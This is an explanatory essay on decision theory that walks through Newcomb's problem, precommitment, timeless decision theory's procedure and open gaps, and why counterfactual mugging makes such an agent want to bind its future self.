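# Why timeless decision theory prefers to bind its future self, and whether it would rewrite itself into an updateless theory

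## Choosing how one will choose: the background before 2009

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. Each theory is a rule that takes the agent's beliefs and desires as inputs and returns an act. Philosophers mostly argue over which act a good rule returns in some awkward case. But an agent can sometimes also choose how it will choose. A person can sign a contract or take a vow, and a program may be able to edit its own code. The agent has to use its current rule to decide whether to do so, which raises the question of whether a rule can recommend its own replacement.

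It can, and the clearest early case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who published it in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells it. A robber breaks into the house of a man named Moe and threatens to shoot Moe's children unless Moe opens the safe. Moe works out that the robber will probably kill the whole family anyway, to stop them from describing the getaway car to the police. So he rationally decides to take a drug that makes him irrational for a short while. He then reels about the room, inviting the robber to kill the children he loves, and the threat becomes pointless because no threat can now make him open the safe.

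The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2009 and 2010. The theory treats a choice as the output of a computation that others may also run or predict. Yudkowsky developed it because he was dissatisfied with an older rule that agents would gladly replace with another. Yet a similar issue arises for TDT. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a TDT agent would pay beforehand to be held to a deal that it turns down when the moment comes. Explaining why requires some older ideas.

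### Seeing and doing

The usual way to rank uncertain options is by expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

The sum runs over the possible states S of the world, and the agent picks the act with the highest total. Writers on these problems usually treat one dollar as one unit of utility.

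The difficulty is that "if" has two readings. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper *Timeless Decision Theory*, which takes its causal graphs from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, separates the two readings with the example of a wet sidewalk. Rain falls on 30% of nights, a sprinkler runs on 20% of nights regardless of the weather, and either one wets the sidewalk. Someone who sees a wet sidewalk should *condition* on that observation, which means ruling out the cases that conflict with it. The sidewalk is wet on 44% of nights, and rain fell on 30 of every 44 of those, so the probability of rain rises from 30% to about 68%.

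Someone who wets the sidewalk by emptying a bucket over it learns nothing about the weather. Wetting it this way is an *intervention*. In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects: from rain to the wet sidewalk, from the sprinkler to the wet sidewalk, and from the wet sidewalk to someone's slipping on it. To intervene on the sidewalk, one cuts the arrows that lead into it, sets it to "wet", and follows the outgoing arrows to work out the effects. The chance of slipping goes up just as it would after a shower, but the probability of rain stays at 30%.

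Evidential decision theory fills in the formula by conditioning on the act, as if the agent had just learned that it would act that way. Causal decision theory fills it in by intervening on the act. The two agree on most everyday choices, because an act is usually correlated with little besides its effects. They disagree when the act is a symptom of something. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) works through a standard example in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. The evidential agent, at least in the theory's plain form, refuses to smoke because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. The causal agent smokes because refusing would not remove the lesion.

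### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the most famous case of this kind in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. A reliable predictor (later literature often calls it Omega) studies an agent and sets out two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. The agent chooses after the predictor has left.

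| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An evidential agent calculates the expected payoff of each act conditional on its choosing that act. If it takes one box, the million is 99% likely to be there, so the expected payoff is $990,000. If it takes both, the million is 1% likely to be there, and the expected payoff is $11,000. The evidential agent therefore takes one box, and with these payoffs it would do the same for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

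A causal agent instead evaluates each act by intervening on it. The agent's character causes both the prediction and the act, and the intervention cuts the arrow from character to act, so the prediction stays the same whichever act the agent considers. If the agent thinks the opaque box is full with probability *p*, then taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. Each column of the table shows the same $1,000 advantage, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes two-boxing as the dominant option.

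Causal agents who reason this way usually get $1,000. Their defenders answer that the problem happens to reward irrational people, which is bad luck rather than evidence against causal reasoning. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate among philosophers without a consensus. He argues that one should take both boxes in set-ups that people could build today, where a predictor exploits ordinary statistical patterns. But he thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts. The chooser could not then tell whether they were the person or the simulation, so even causal decision theory would favour one box.

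In the standard problem, as Neal specifies it, the chooser has ample time to deliberate after the predictor has filled the boxes, so the deliberation cannot affect the boxes' contents. If the causal agent deliberates the day before the boxes are filled, its answer changes.

### Binding a later self

People's preferences about a future choice often change when the time to choose arrives. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 prefer to take the $100 immediately. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency, and the usual explanation is impatience. The value people place on a small, early reward rises sharply as it gets close and temporarily exceeds the value they place on the larger, later one.

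An agent that foresees such a reversal has a reason to bind itself, that is, to fix its later choice in advance. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship came within hearing of the Sirens. An employee who never manages to save can join a scheme that diverts part of each month's pay into a retirement fund and charges a penalty for early withdrawal. In both cases the person binds a later self whose preferences look defective, either because it is under a spell or because it overvalues small, immediate rewards.

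Reversals can also arise without impatience, as Yudkowsky shows with a two-player game from the philosopher Edward McClennen. Row moves first, and Column sees Row's move before replying. Suppose Row can play safe, which gives each player $1, or take a risk and let Column decide the outcome. Column can then share, which gives each player $3, or grab, which gives Column $4 and Row nothing. Once Row has taken the risk, Column does better by grabbing. Row can foresee this and plays safe, so Column gets $1. Column would gain by binding itself before the game. If it could sign an enforceable promise to share, Row would take the risk and Column would get $3.

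Column wants more money throughout, but the facts it treats as settled change. Before the game, Row's move still depends on what Row expects of Column, so a promise can influence it. By the time Column replies, Row has already moved, so keeping the promise to share would cost Column $1 and gain it nothing.

Newcomb's problem puts a causal agent in the same position. The agent wants its later self to take one box while it can still influence the prediction, but prefers to take two once the prediction is fixed. A policy is a complete rule for what to do after each possible observation, and *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) identifies taking one box as the best policy *ex ante*, or judged from before the problem begins. Causal decision theory falls short by that measure.

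A causal agent still differs from an evidential agent even when it plans ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it two contracts. The first commits it to taking one box in Newcomb's problem and takes effect before the prediction. The second commits it to not smoking in the lesion problem and takes effect before the cancer spreads. Each contract requires the agent to give up a sure $1,000 that goes together with bad news. The causal agent eagerly signs the first, because signing causes the predictor to fill the box, but it gains nothing from the second, because signing has no effect on the lesion.

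Contracts need someone to enforce them, and it is less clear whether an agent could rely on a resolution alone. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983 shows the difficulty. A billionaire will pay a million dollars tomorrow morning to anyone who, at midnight tonight, *intends* to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that causes one day of illness. The money arrives before the time for drinking, so by the afternoon nobody has a reason to drink. Someone who foresees this will struggle to form the intention. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier answered that a rational agent follows whichever way of deliberating serves it best overall, even when that means carrying out a plan against its preferences at the time. Such an agent drinks the toxin and so can honestly intend to, though many philosophers find that conclusion absurd.

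### Wanting a different rule

Humans find it difficult to bind themselves, and their attempts work only some of the time. A program that can rewrite itself can more easily replace the rule that would have made the unwanted choice. This moves attention from single choices to the whole procedure behind them. That procedure may itself be faulty, and Yudkowsky introduces the term *reflectively inconsistent* for an agent that, judging by its own present rule, would rather run a different one.

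Reflective inconsistency generalises dynamic inconsistency. An agent that now prefers one act for tomorrow, but foresees that its rule will select another, has a motive to change the rule if the benefits of doing so outweigh the drawbacks. An agent that foresees its own dynamic inconsistency and can consider such a change is therefore also reflectively inconsistent. However, an agent can be reflectively inconsistent without being dynamically inconsistent. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, imagines a being that pays only those who list their options in English and pick the last in alphabetical order. Nearly any agent would want to follow that rule while the offer stands, even if its preferences between particular acts never reverse. People who accept the definition of reflective inconsistency disagree about whether such a wish counts against the agent's present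 rule.

The ordinary case is a causal agent that expects a Newcomb problem. Suppose it learns on Monday that a predictor will read its code on Tuesday, fill the boxes, and let it choose on Wednesday. On Monday it can either keep its code or rewrite itself into a program that takes one box. It evaluates both acts by intervention, as it always does. Because the code is a cause of the prediction, these interventions affect what the predictor puts in the boxes, while an intervention on Wednesday would come too late to do so.

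- If it keeps its code, the predictor will probably foresee two boxes. The million is there with probability 1%, and the agent collects the $1,000 regardless, for an expected $11,000.
- If it rewrites itself, the million is there with probability 99%, for an expected $990,000.

The causal agent rewrites itself, and would pay up to $979,000 for the chance. It decides to do this by causal reasoning, which it still accepts.

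Suppose the predictor read the agent's code on Sunday. Rewriting the code on Monday could not affect the prediction, so a program that takes one box would lose $1,000. A careful causal agent would therefore write a successor, meaning the algorithm it runs after the rewrite, that takes one box if the predictor read its code after the rewrite and two boxes if the predictor read it earlier. The successor's choices would always depend on the date of the rewrite, which is a little strange because that date affects neither the money at stake nor the predictor's accuracy.

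Causal theorists concede most of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a common position, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to take one box. The first verdict is about preparing for the choice, and the second is about acting once the circumstances are fixed and it is too late to prepare. Moe's case has the same structure, since taking the drug was sensible but what he did under its influence was not.

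An evidential agent takes one box in the standard problem, so it has nothing to rewrite there. This changes if both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing the million there. An evidential agent that sees the money has already conditioned on the box's being full, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents. It therefore takes both boxes, as the causal agent does, and the predictor will usually have foreseen this and left the box empty. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives the expected winnings of either agent as $11,000. Each would accept a binding commitment to take one box on finding the million, because that raises the figure to $990,010. (These figures fit a predictor that is right 99% of the time and an agent that takes the $1,000 whenever it finds the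 other box empty.) The loss here comes from updating on what the agent has seen, so evaluating acts by conditioning instead of intervention does not prevent it.

By January 2008 Yudkowsky was arguing, in *Regret of Rationality*, that an agent with access to its own code should not have to patch itself before each such problem. An agent that expects problems of this family, without knowing their exact form, would want a general disposition that does well on them, and he asked whether anyone could specify one formally. He answered that he had worked out a theory himself, but had shelved it when the write-up began growing into a small book.

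## How timeless decision theory reaches a decision

Yudkowsky did not publish his theory for another year and a half, though he drew on it in his essays about free will. In July 2009 he posted *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, which listed puzzles the theory could not handle but did not set out the theory itself. He wrote that explaining it would take a long series of posts, and that he had more pressing things to write unless someone let him do it as a PhD thesis. Other contributors to LessWrong, the forum where he posted, had to guess how the theory worked. In mid-August one of them, the computer engineer Wei Dai, saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish it soon and proposed an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai also asked why Yudkowsky had never mentioned that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that one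 could in principle work out, such as the answer to a long multiplication.

Yudkowsky answered within a week with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a list of starting ideas from which a reader with the right background could rebuild the theory. His paper of more than a hundred pages followed in 2010. Together they give this procedure:

1. Draw a causal graph of the situation. Include a node for each relevant computation whose output the agent does not yet know, among them the agent's own decision.
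2. Condition on what the agent knows, including the starting state of its own decision computation.
3. For each available act, intervene on the node for the output of that computation, set it to that act, and work out what follows.
4. Return the act with the highest expected utility.

Most of what is new in the theory is in the graph, since steps 3 and 4 resemble causal decision theory except that the agent intervenes on a different variable.

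### Two calculators

Suppose a factory on Earth builds two calculators, sets both to multiply 123 by 456, and ships one to Mars and the other to Venus. An observer who has inspected every transistor in both machines but has not done the multiplication does not know what either screen will show. If the observer then learns that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, they know that the Venus calculator shows the same number, even if no signal has had time to travel between the planets.

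A causal graph that contains only physical objects cannot reproduce this inference. A common cause can correlate two variables, as the lesion did with smoking and cancer, but the correlation should vanish once an observer knows the common cause, which is then said to *screen off* each variable from the other. For example, if two sealed envelopes contain copies of one letter, someone who has not read the letter learns about the Venus envelope by opening the Mars envelope, but someone who read it before the envelopes left Earth learns nothing further. The calculators seem to break this rule, because their displays are still correlated after the observer has inspected everything physical that they have in common. The only relevant thing the observer does not know is the product of 123 and 456, so Yudkowsky adds a node for it, with arrows to both displays.

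Yudkowsky's 2010 paper places the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune, where both compute 678 × 987. A trustworthy source says that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, so a reasonable person gives each number a 50% chance of appearing in Mongolia, and the same on Neptune. If the graph has no node for the product, the two displays are independent in it, and there is a 25% chance that the calculator in Mongolia shows the first number while the one on Neptune shows the second. A ticket that pays $100 for that combination would then be worth $25. But anyone who trusts the calculators expects them to show the same number, and shouldn't pay even ten cents for the ticket.

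In Yudkowsky's account, the extra node represents something the agent does not know. It belongs in the model because uncertainty about arithmetic follows the same rules as uncertainty about ordinary causes. If two of three slightly unreliable calculators show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086, an observer will infer the product from the displays and conclude that the third calculator has probably made an error. Yudkowsky denies that including the node commits anyone to treating numbers as physical objects that act on the displays.

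### The agent's decision as an output

Deciding is also a computation, and an agent does not know the output until the computation finishes. The *logical decision node* represents that output, wherever the computation is run or predicted. Arrows lead from the node to the agent's act and to anything else that depends on the output.

The paper uses the example of Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer, to explain why an agent might need such a node. At 7 a.m. experimenters copy Andy and let the copy face Newcomb's problem in a simulation. They fill the opaque box only if the copy takes one box. At 8 a.m. the original Andy chooses. Someone who inspected Andy's complete state at 7 a.m., like the person who inspected the calculators, may not know what either Andy will do but expects both to do the same thing. Their graph therefore needs a node with arrows to both choices.

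Yudkowsky contrasts this with the reasoning of Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand such games. Bob sees the next player take one box and correctly expects it to hold a million dollars. But on his own turn, he treats the contents as independent of his choice. He must therefore imagine the same computation returning "one box" in the simulation and "both boxes" in the room. Yudkowsky objects that Bob has dropped the graph he used to predict everyone else's results and made a special case of himself.

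The paper also gives the causal theorist a reply. If some force the predictor did not foresee pressed the button for the player, taking both boxes would always yield $1,000 more, as Bob calculates. No experiment can settle the matter, because the theories disagree about what would have followed from choices the agent did not make.

An agent could also intervene on something between its act and its abstract computation. *Decision theory: Why Pearl helps reduce "could" and "would"*, a 2009 LessWrong post, compares three agents that each set a different node in a causal graph. In Newcomb's problem, the first sets its physical act and takes both boxes. The second sets its "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions, and takes one box because the predictor has scanned that circuitry. The third, the TDT agent, sets the output of its algorithm and also takes one box.

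The second and third agents choose differently in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the other player runs the same algorithm but cannot scan the agent. The agent that sets its circuitry defects, because its circuitry has no physical effect on the other player. The TDT agent cooperates if it thinks both choices are likely enough to come from the same algorithm.

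### The formula

*Ingredients* states the rule in one line, which in ordinary notation reads:

argmax over A of Σ Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

- *A* is one of the acts open to the agent, and *O* is one of the possible outcomes. The sum runs over all the outcomes.
- Utility(*O*) is how much the agent wants the outcome.
- "This computation" is the calculation that the formula itself describes. "This computation yields *A*" sets the logical decision node to *A*.
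- The symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would follow". Here the agent works out what would follow by intervening on the graph.
- The vertical bar means "given", and **"rest of universe"** stands for everything else that the agent takes as known. The agent's observations enter the formula here, so it has already ruled out the cases that conflict with them when it compares acts.
- "Argmax" returns the act for which the sum is largest.

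The formula refers to itself, which Yudkowsky compares to the logician Kurt Gödel's technique for building mathematical statements about themselves. The intervention keeps this from causing an endless loop, because the agent doesn't have to predict its own output in order to calculate it. The agent assumes an output, follows the outgoing arrows, and then does the same for the next candidate.

Intervention also prevents a subtler error, which Yudkowsky discusses in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). Suppose an agent that knows it always picks the best act has found one worth 7 and is now evaluating one worth 6. If it treated choosing the second act as evidence, it could falsely infer that this act must be worth at least 7. An agent that sets the output by intervention infers nothing about the reasons for that output, so it still values the second act at 6.

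### Newcomb's problem through the procedure

The paper supposes a predictor that is right 999 times in 1,000. In the agent's graph, one arrow leads from the logical decision node to the act in the room, and another leads from that node to the prediction. A third leads from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box. The agent then conditions on what it knows, including its own code, the rules of the game, and the fact that the predictor has left. It still does not know the output of its decision, because it has not finished deciding.

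It now sets the node to each act in turn.

- If the output is "one box", the predictor foresaw this with probability 0.999. The expected payoff is 0.999 × $1,000,000 = $999,000.
- If the output is "both boxes", the predictor foresaw that with probability 0.999. The expected payoff is 0.001 × $1,001,000 + 0.999 × $1,000 = $2,000.

The agent takes one box. An evidential agent would calculate the same two figures, but the TDT agent gets them because the prediction is downstream of the variable the agent sets.

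Yudkowsky argues that the causal agent's figures are also inaccurate forecasts. Suppose the predictor has filled the box in 63 of the last 100 games, and a causal agent that has not yet foreseen its own choice puts the probability of a full box at 63%. It expects $631,000 from taking both boxes and will almost certainly receive $1,000. Suppose there is also a third button, which takes both boxes and places a $100 bet that returns $500 if the opaque box is full. The agent calculates an expected profit of $215 from the bet, so it presses the button and very probably loses its $100. A causal agent can avoid this loss if it knows its own decision in advance. A TDT agent does not need that knowledge, because it calculates a separate probability of a full box for each output it considers.

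The natural objection is that a choice at 8 a.m. cannot change what someone put in a box earlier. Yudkowsky agrees, and proposes that decision theorists stop talking about "changing" outcomes. He discusses a variant by the mathematics writer Martin Gardner, in which the player sees a large number and wins the million if it is prime. The predictor has written down a prime only if it expected the player to take one box. Gardner remarked that no act of will can make a composite number prime. Yudkowsky answers that no act of will can change the player's decision either, because it is also the fixed result of a fixed computation. The player still determines the decision by carrying out the computation, and so determines which kind of number the predictor wrote. People who think that an agent controls only the physical effects of its acts will not accept this sense of "determines", and their disagreement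 with Yudkowsky repeats much of the old dispute over Newcomb's problem.

TDT treats predictions the same way when the agent has already seen the result, as in Parfit's hitchhiker. A selfish driver finds a selfish traveller dying in the desert and will take them to town only if the driver foresees that they will pay $100 on arrival. Nothing enforces the payment. Once in town, a causal or evidential agent keeps the $100, so the driver would have left either one behind. The TDT agent knows that it is in town, but the driver's decision is downstream of the logical decision node, so Yudkowsky has the agent recalculate that decision for each possible output. If the output were "do not pay", the driver would have driven off, so the agent pays.

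The agent recalculates whatever depends on its output, including facts it already knows, and keeps everything else as observed. The result of a coin toss doesn't depend on the agent's output, so it stays fixed, which is why the theory has trouble with counterfactual mugging.

### Why the agent conditions first

An intervention leaves the probabilities of earlier causes where they were, as the bucket did with the rain. Those probabilities are accurate only if the agent has already taken account of what it knows. Yudkowsky's example is a version of the smoking-lesion problem with chewing gum in place of cigarettes, which he prefers because smoking really does cause cancer. A gene called CGTA makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. The gum itself gives some protection, as the death rates show:

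| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Suppose that 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers have the gene. (These percentages are illustrative and are not Yudkowsky's.) Then about 81% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with about 20% of non-chewers. An evidential agent that compares these figures gives up gum, just as it gave up smoking in the lesion problem.

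A TDT agent first examines the starting state of its own computation, which includes its utility function. If it finds a craving for gum there, and the craving is a sure sign of the gene, it already knows it has the gene. Its final choice provides no further evidence about the gene, because the starting state screens off the gene from the choice. The agent compares an 89% risk of death if it chews with a 99% risk if it doesn't, and chews. An agent that found it lacked the gene would compare 8% with 11% and also chew. Even if some doubt remained, the agent would use the same probability of having the gene, *q*, for both acts, and chewing would lower its risk of death by 3 + 7*q* percentage points.

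The philosopher Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory in a similar way in the 1980s, arguing that an agent which notices its own craving, or "tickle", gains no further evidence from giving in to it. But Eells concluded that an evidential agent would then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. TDT avoids this result because, as the calculators illustrate, complete knowledge of a starting state screens off the physical causes of a choice, such as a gene, but does not reveal the computation's output. The predictor's forecast therefore remains correlated with the choice.

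A TDT agent conditions on the starting state of its program, which screens off the rest of the past, and then separates out its remaining uncertainty about what the program will output. Writers often describe this step as cutting the decision off from the past, and Yudkowsky himself, in his 2009 post, wrote of surgery that severs the output from its initial conditions. In 2012, however, he corrected a LessWrong contributor who had described the theory that way, objecting that nothing in the real world is uncaused and that pretending otherwise leads to paradoxes.

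The gum problem shows the difference. Suppose half of all people chew gum. The percentages above then imply that half have the gene. An agent that only severed its choice from the past would give itself a 50% chance of having the gene and expect a 48.5% risk of death if it chewed. But if it has a telltale craving, its real risk is 89%. Both calculations recommend gum, but the first would lead the agent to misjudge its life expectancy and accept bad bets about its genes. In either case, the agent still sets the logical decision node directly. According to the author's comment on the explanatory post, the agent first conditions on its information, and only then treats its output as uncorrelated with everything except its effects.

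The 2010 paper solves the gum problem differently. Yudkowsky first asks how the statistics could have arisen. If everyone reasoned causally, everyone who read the research would chew gum, and chewing would no longer indicate the gene among those readers. He therefore imagines a population in which people without the gene run an evidential computation that avoids gum, while people with it run another computation that chews. Louie runs the second computation but may not know whether he has the gene. The gene determines which computation his brain runs but does not affect what either computation outputs, much as a factory can determine which sum a calculator performs but not the answer.

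If Louie supposes that his computation outputs "no gum", he must suppose the same for everyone who runs it. Avoiding gum would then no longer be a sign of lacking the gene, and more people would die of abscesses. This version covers an agent that is unsure what kind of mind it has, whereas Yudkowsky says in the 2009 account that an agent that cannot observe its own utility function falls outside the theory as formulated.

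### What the theory leaves unspecified

The paper's section on "the timeless decision procedure" is about two pages long and contains no formal algorithm. Yudkowsky postpones the algorithm because he wants to add "some significant extra steps", which he relates to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. Roughly, an act is ratifiable if the agent would still prefer it after assuming that this act was its final decision. Yudkowsky says a worked problem would show why the steps are needed, but the paper goes on to discuss free will and determinism and ends without giving the problem or the steps.

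The paper also gives no method for assigning probabilities to the unknown outputs of computations in the graph. Yudkowsky suggests that for now one could "ask a human mathematician". The paper has no principled treatment of imperfect prediction either. If a predictor's shortcut provably returns the same answer as Andy's own deliberation, one node can represent both. For a predictor that errs once in a thousand games, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's output to the prediction and attaches a probability to it, as in the calculation above.

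He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and attributes the difficulty to the graphs, because a single network does not easily represent both uncertain causes and mathematical implications. Knowing the first link in a chain of uncertain causes leaves the last one in doubt, whereas knowing that the first statement in a chain of implications is true establishes all the rest. He expects the advice to stay the same as long as the predictor is nearly perfect.

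*Ingredients* adds that the theory lacks a general way to draw graphs in which computations depend on one another, are only loosely correlated, or reason about one another without running a full simulation. The standard puzzles supply the graph, but an agent in the real world would have to discover it, including which other agents count as running the same computation. Yudkowsky has said he could describe the new nodes intuitively but did not know how to define them as rigorously as Pearl had defined causal networks. He also points out that causal decision theorists had usually taken their counterfactuals as given without explaining how to compute them, so TDT is an advance by comparison.

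The July 2009 post also restricts TDT to cases where other agents' behaviour depends only on the choice the TDT agent makes. Newcomb's predictor meets this condition, and so does an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma who is known to reason identically. But suppose each player will cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on its own. Each then has to work out how the other's choice depends on how its own choice depends on the other's, and so on. Symmetry cuts this regress short in some cases, but Yudkowsky had no general way to resolve it.

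The hardest gap in the formula is how the agent should work out what would follow if its computation had a particular output. A computation has only one possible output, so a TDT agent considering five acts is asking what would follow from at least four logical impossibilities, without yet knowing which they are. Yudkowsky accepts this and replies that an agent can reason sensibly about an impossibility it has not yet recognised, as mathematicians did when they explored what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. This reply explains why such reasoning need not be absurd, but it does not provide a method for doing it.

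The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) found the same omission in functional decision theory, the successor to TDT that Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz notes that they do not explain how to compute the probabilities of outcomes under such a supposition, and that they list this as their main open question. He asks why the agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain act in this problem, an ordinary claim that might be true or false.

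## The problem that exposed the conflict, 2009

TDT's gaps make its advice hard to work out in complicated situations. Counterfactual mugging is simple enough that TDT gives a fairly clear answer, but the agent would earlier have paid for a contract that ruled out that answer. The LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), five months before Yudkowsky published the ingredients of his theory.

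### The deal

The predictor tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks for $100, as it had planned to do on tails. On heads it would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. The predictor can work out what the agent would do on tails even when the coin lands heads.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. The agent knows the predictor is honest, so it has no reason to hope that the coin really landed heads. The two will never meet again, so paying cannot earn the agent a reputation. Nesov adds in a postscript that the coin is deterministic. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, so someone might pay in the hope of enriching a copy in a branch where the coin landed heads. But Nesov's coin lands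 tails in practically every branch, so hardly any such copies exist.

The agent also learns of the deal only after the toss. With advance warning, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it ever refused the predictor's request. On tails it would then have to choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, and it would pay under any decision theory. Because it has no warning, whether it pays depends only on what Nesov calls its "ritual of cognition".

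One reader of Nesov's post tried to give a more everyday version of the problem. A sweepstakes company sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize. When only two tickets remain, its van comes to your house while you are out, and your neighbour Bob buys one for you. The ticket loses, and Bob asks you for his $100. Other readers said they would repay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Some of their other reasons were that Bob is a friend and that repaying him encourages more such favours, but Nesov had excluded reasons like these. The predictor also pays only if you would have paid when you lost, while Bob might have given the winnings even to a neighbour who would not have repaid him.

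The philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described a similar case in 2007, as a comment on Nesov's post points out, and credited it to Josh von Korff, then a physics student at Berkeley. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The god gives the traveller a gold coin if and only if the traveller would have given a beggar a penny. A traveller who plans to do well on average gives pennies to beggars, even though no beggar ever repays them.

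### The same procedure before and after the toss

Suppose first that the agent does hear about the deal in advance and uses TDT to choose a policy for tails. The possible outputs of its logical decision node are "pay on tails" and "refuse on tails". Arrows lead from that node to the agent's act and to the prediction, because on heads the predictor works out what this same computation would return on hearing "tails". The coin has its own node, and no arrow leads to it from the decision. The agent sets the decision node to each output in turn and works out the payoffs:

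| | Coin lands tails | Coin lands heads | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays on tails | −$100 | $10,000 | 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 |
| Agent refuses on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The TDT agent chooses to pay, and would give up any sum below $4,950 for a contract that held it to that choice.

Now suppose the agent runs the procedure after the predictor has announced tails. It draws the same graph, but in the second step of TDT it conditions on what it knows, which now includes the result of the toss. It then sets the decision node to "pay". The coin is not downstream of that node, so it stays tails. The prediction is downstream, so it becomes "this agent will pay", but on tails the prediction does not affect the payoff. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so the agent refuses.

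The graph, the intervention and the payoffs are the same in both runs. Only the probability of tails has changed, from 0.5 to 1. If the agent gives tails a probability of *t*, a policy of paying is worth

$10,000 × (1 − *t*) − $100 × *t*

which is positive as long as *t* is below about 99%. At *t* = 0.95, for example, it is worth $405. A TDT agent with even a modest doubt about the coin would therefore still pay, and it is the predictor's honesty that removes the doubt.

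This reversal has a different source from the one in Newcomb's problem, where the causal agent changes its answer because it can no longer influence the prediction. A TDT agent still treats the prediction as downstream of its output, but once it has correctly updated on the true report of tails, it has nothing to gain from a favourable prediction. It has not become impatient.

Readers of Nesov's post disagreed about this step. One imagined the predictor saying that the coin had landed heads, and that it would have paid $10,000 if it had not foreseen a refusal on tails. This reader argued that anyone who heard this would wish they were the sort of person who pays, and that anyone who wants to be that sort of person should pay when asked. Another reader objected that this treats heads and tails as equally likely even though the coin has already landed. Both calculate correctly, but the first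 uses the probabilities from before the toss and the second uses those from after it. The LessWrong wiki's entry on counterfactual mugging reports general agreement that an agent that can bind itself in advance should do so, but people disagree about what it should do if it has not.

### When the predictor makes mistakes

Paying can be worthwhile even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *q*, whichever policy the agent has. If the coin lands heads, an agent that would pay receives the $10,000 with probability *q*, while an agent that would refuse receives it with probability 1 − *q*, because the predictor sometimes wrongly expects it to pay.

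- A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × *q* × $10,000 − $50.
- A policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × (1 − *q*) × $10,000.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain from paying:

0.5 × (2*q* − 1) × $10,000 − $50

With a perfect predictor this is $4,950. At *q* = 0.9, the agent that pays expects $4,450 and the agent that refuses expects $500, so the gain is $3,950. The gain is positive for any *q* above 0.505. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai states more generally that paying is best if choosing to pay makes a prediction of payment more likely by a large enough margin. The margin, 2*q* − 1, must exceed the price divided by the prize. The same condition gives the 50.05% threshold in Newcomb's problem, where the agent gives up $1,000 for a chance at $1,000,000.

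Once the agent has conditioned on tails, *q* no longer affects the calculation, because paying costs $100 whether the predictor is perfect or guesses at random.

The advance calculation also depends on who else the agent might meet. A reader of Nesov's post proposed a second predictor, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first predictor and nothing to anyone who would have paid. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise meets the first predictor, a policy of paying is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and one of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%.

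Some readers answered that a third predictor with the opposite habits is just as likely as No-mega, so the two possibilities cancel. Another answered that No-mega hardly matters once the first predictor has appeared. This second answer requires conditioning on the predictor's arrival but not on how the coin landed, so anyone who relies on it needs a reason to treat the two observations differently.

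### Yudkowsky's admission

Yudkowsky included the problem in his July 2009 list of puzzles that TDT could not handle. He thought the agent should pay, and he called paying the only reflectively consistent answer because an agent that expects to meet many such problems will rewrite itself into one that pays. But he said he had no "general theory which replies 'Yes'". When the predictor asks for payment, the agent already knows that it will not get the prize. Yudkowsky wanted the agent to decide as if it did not know how the coin had landed, and then to carry out that decision despite knowing. He had no formal way to make a decision in one state of knowledge depend on what the agent would have decided in another.

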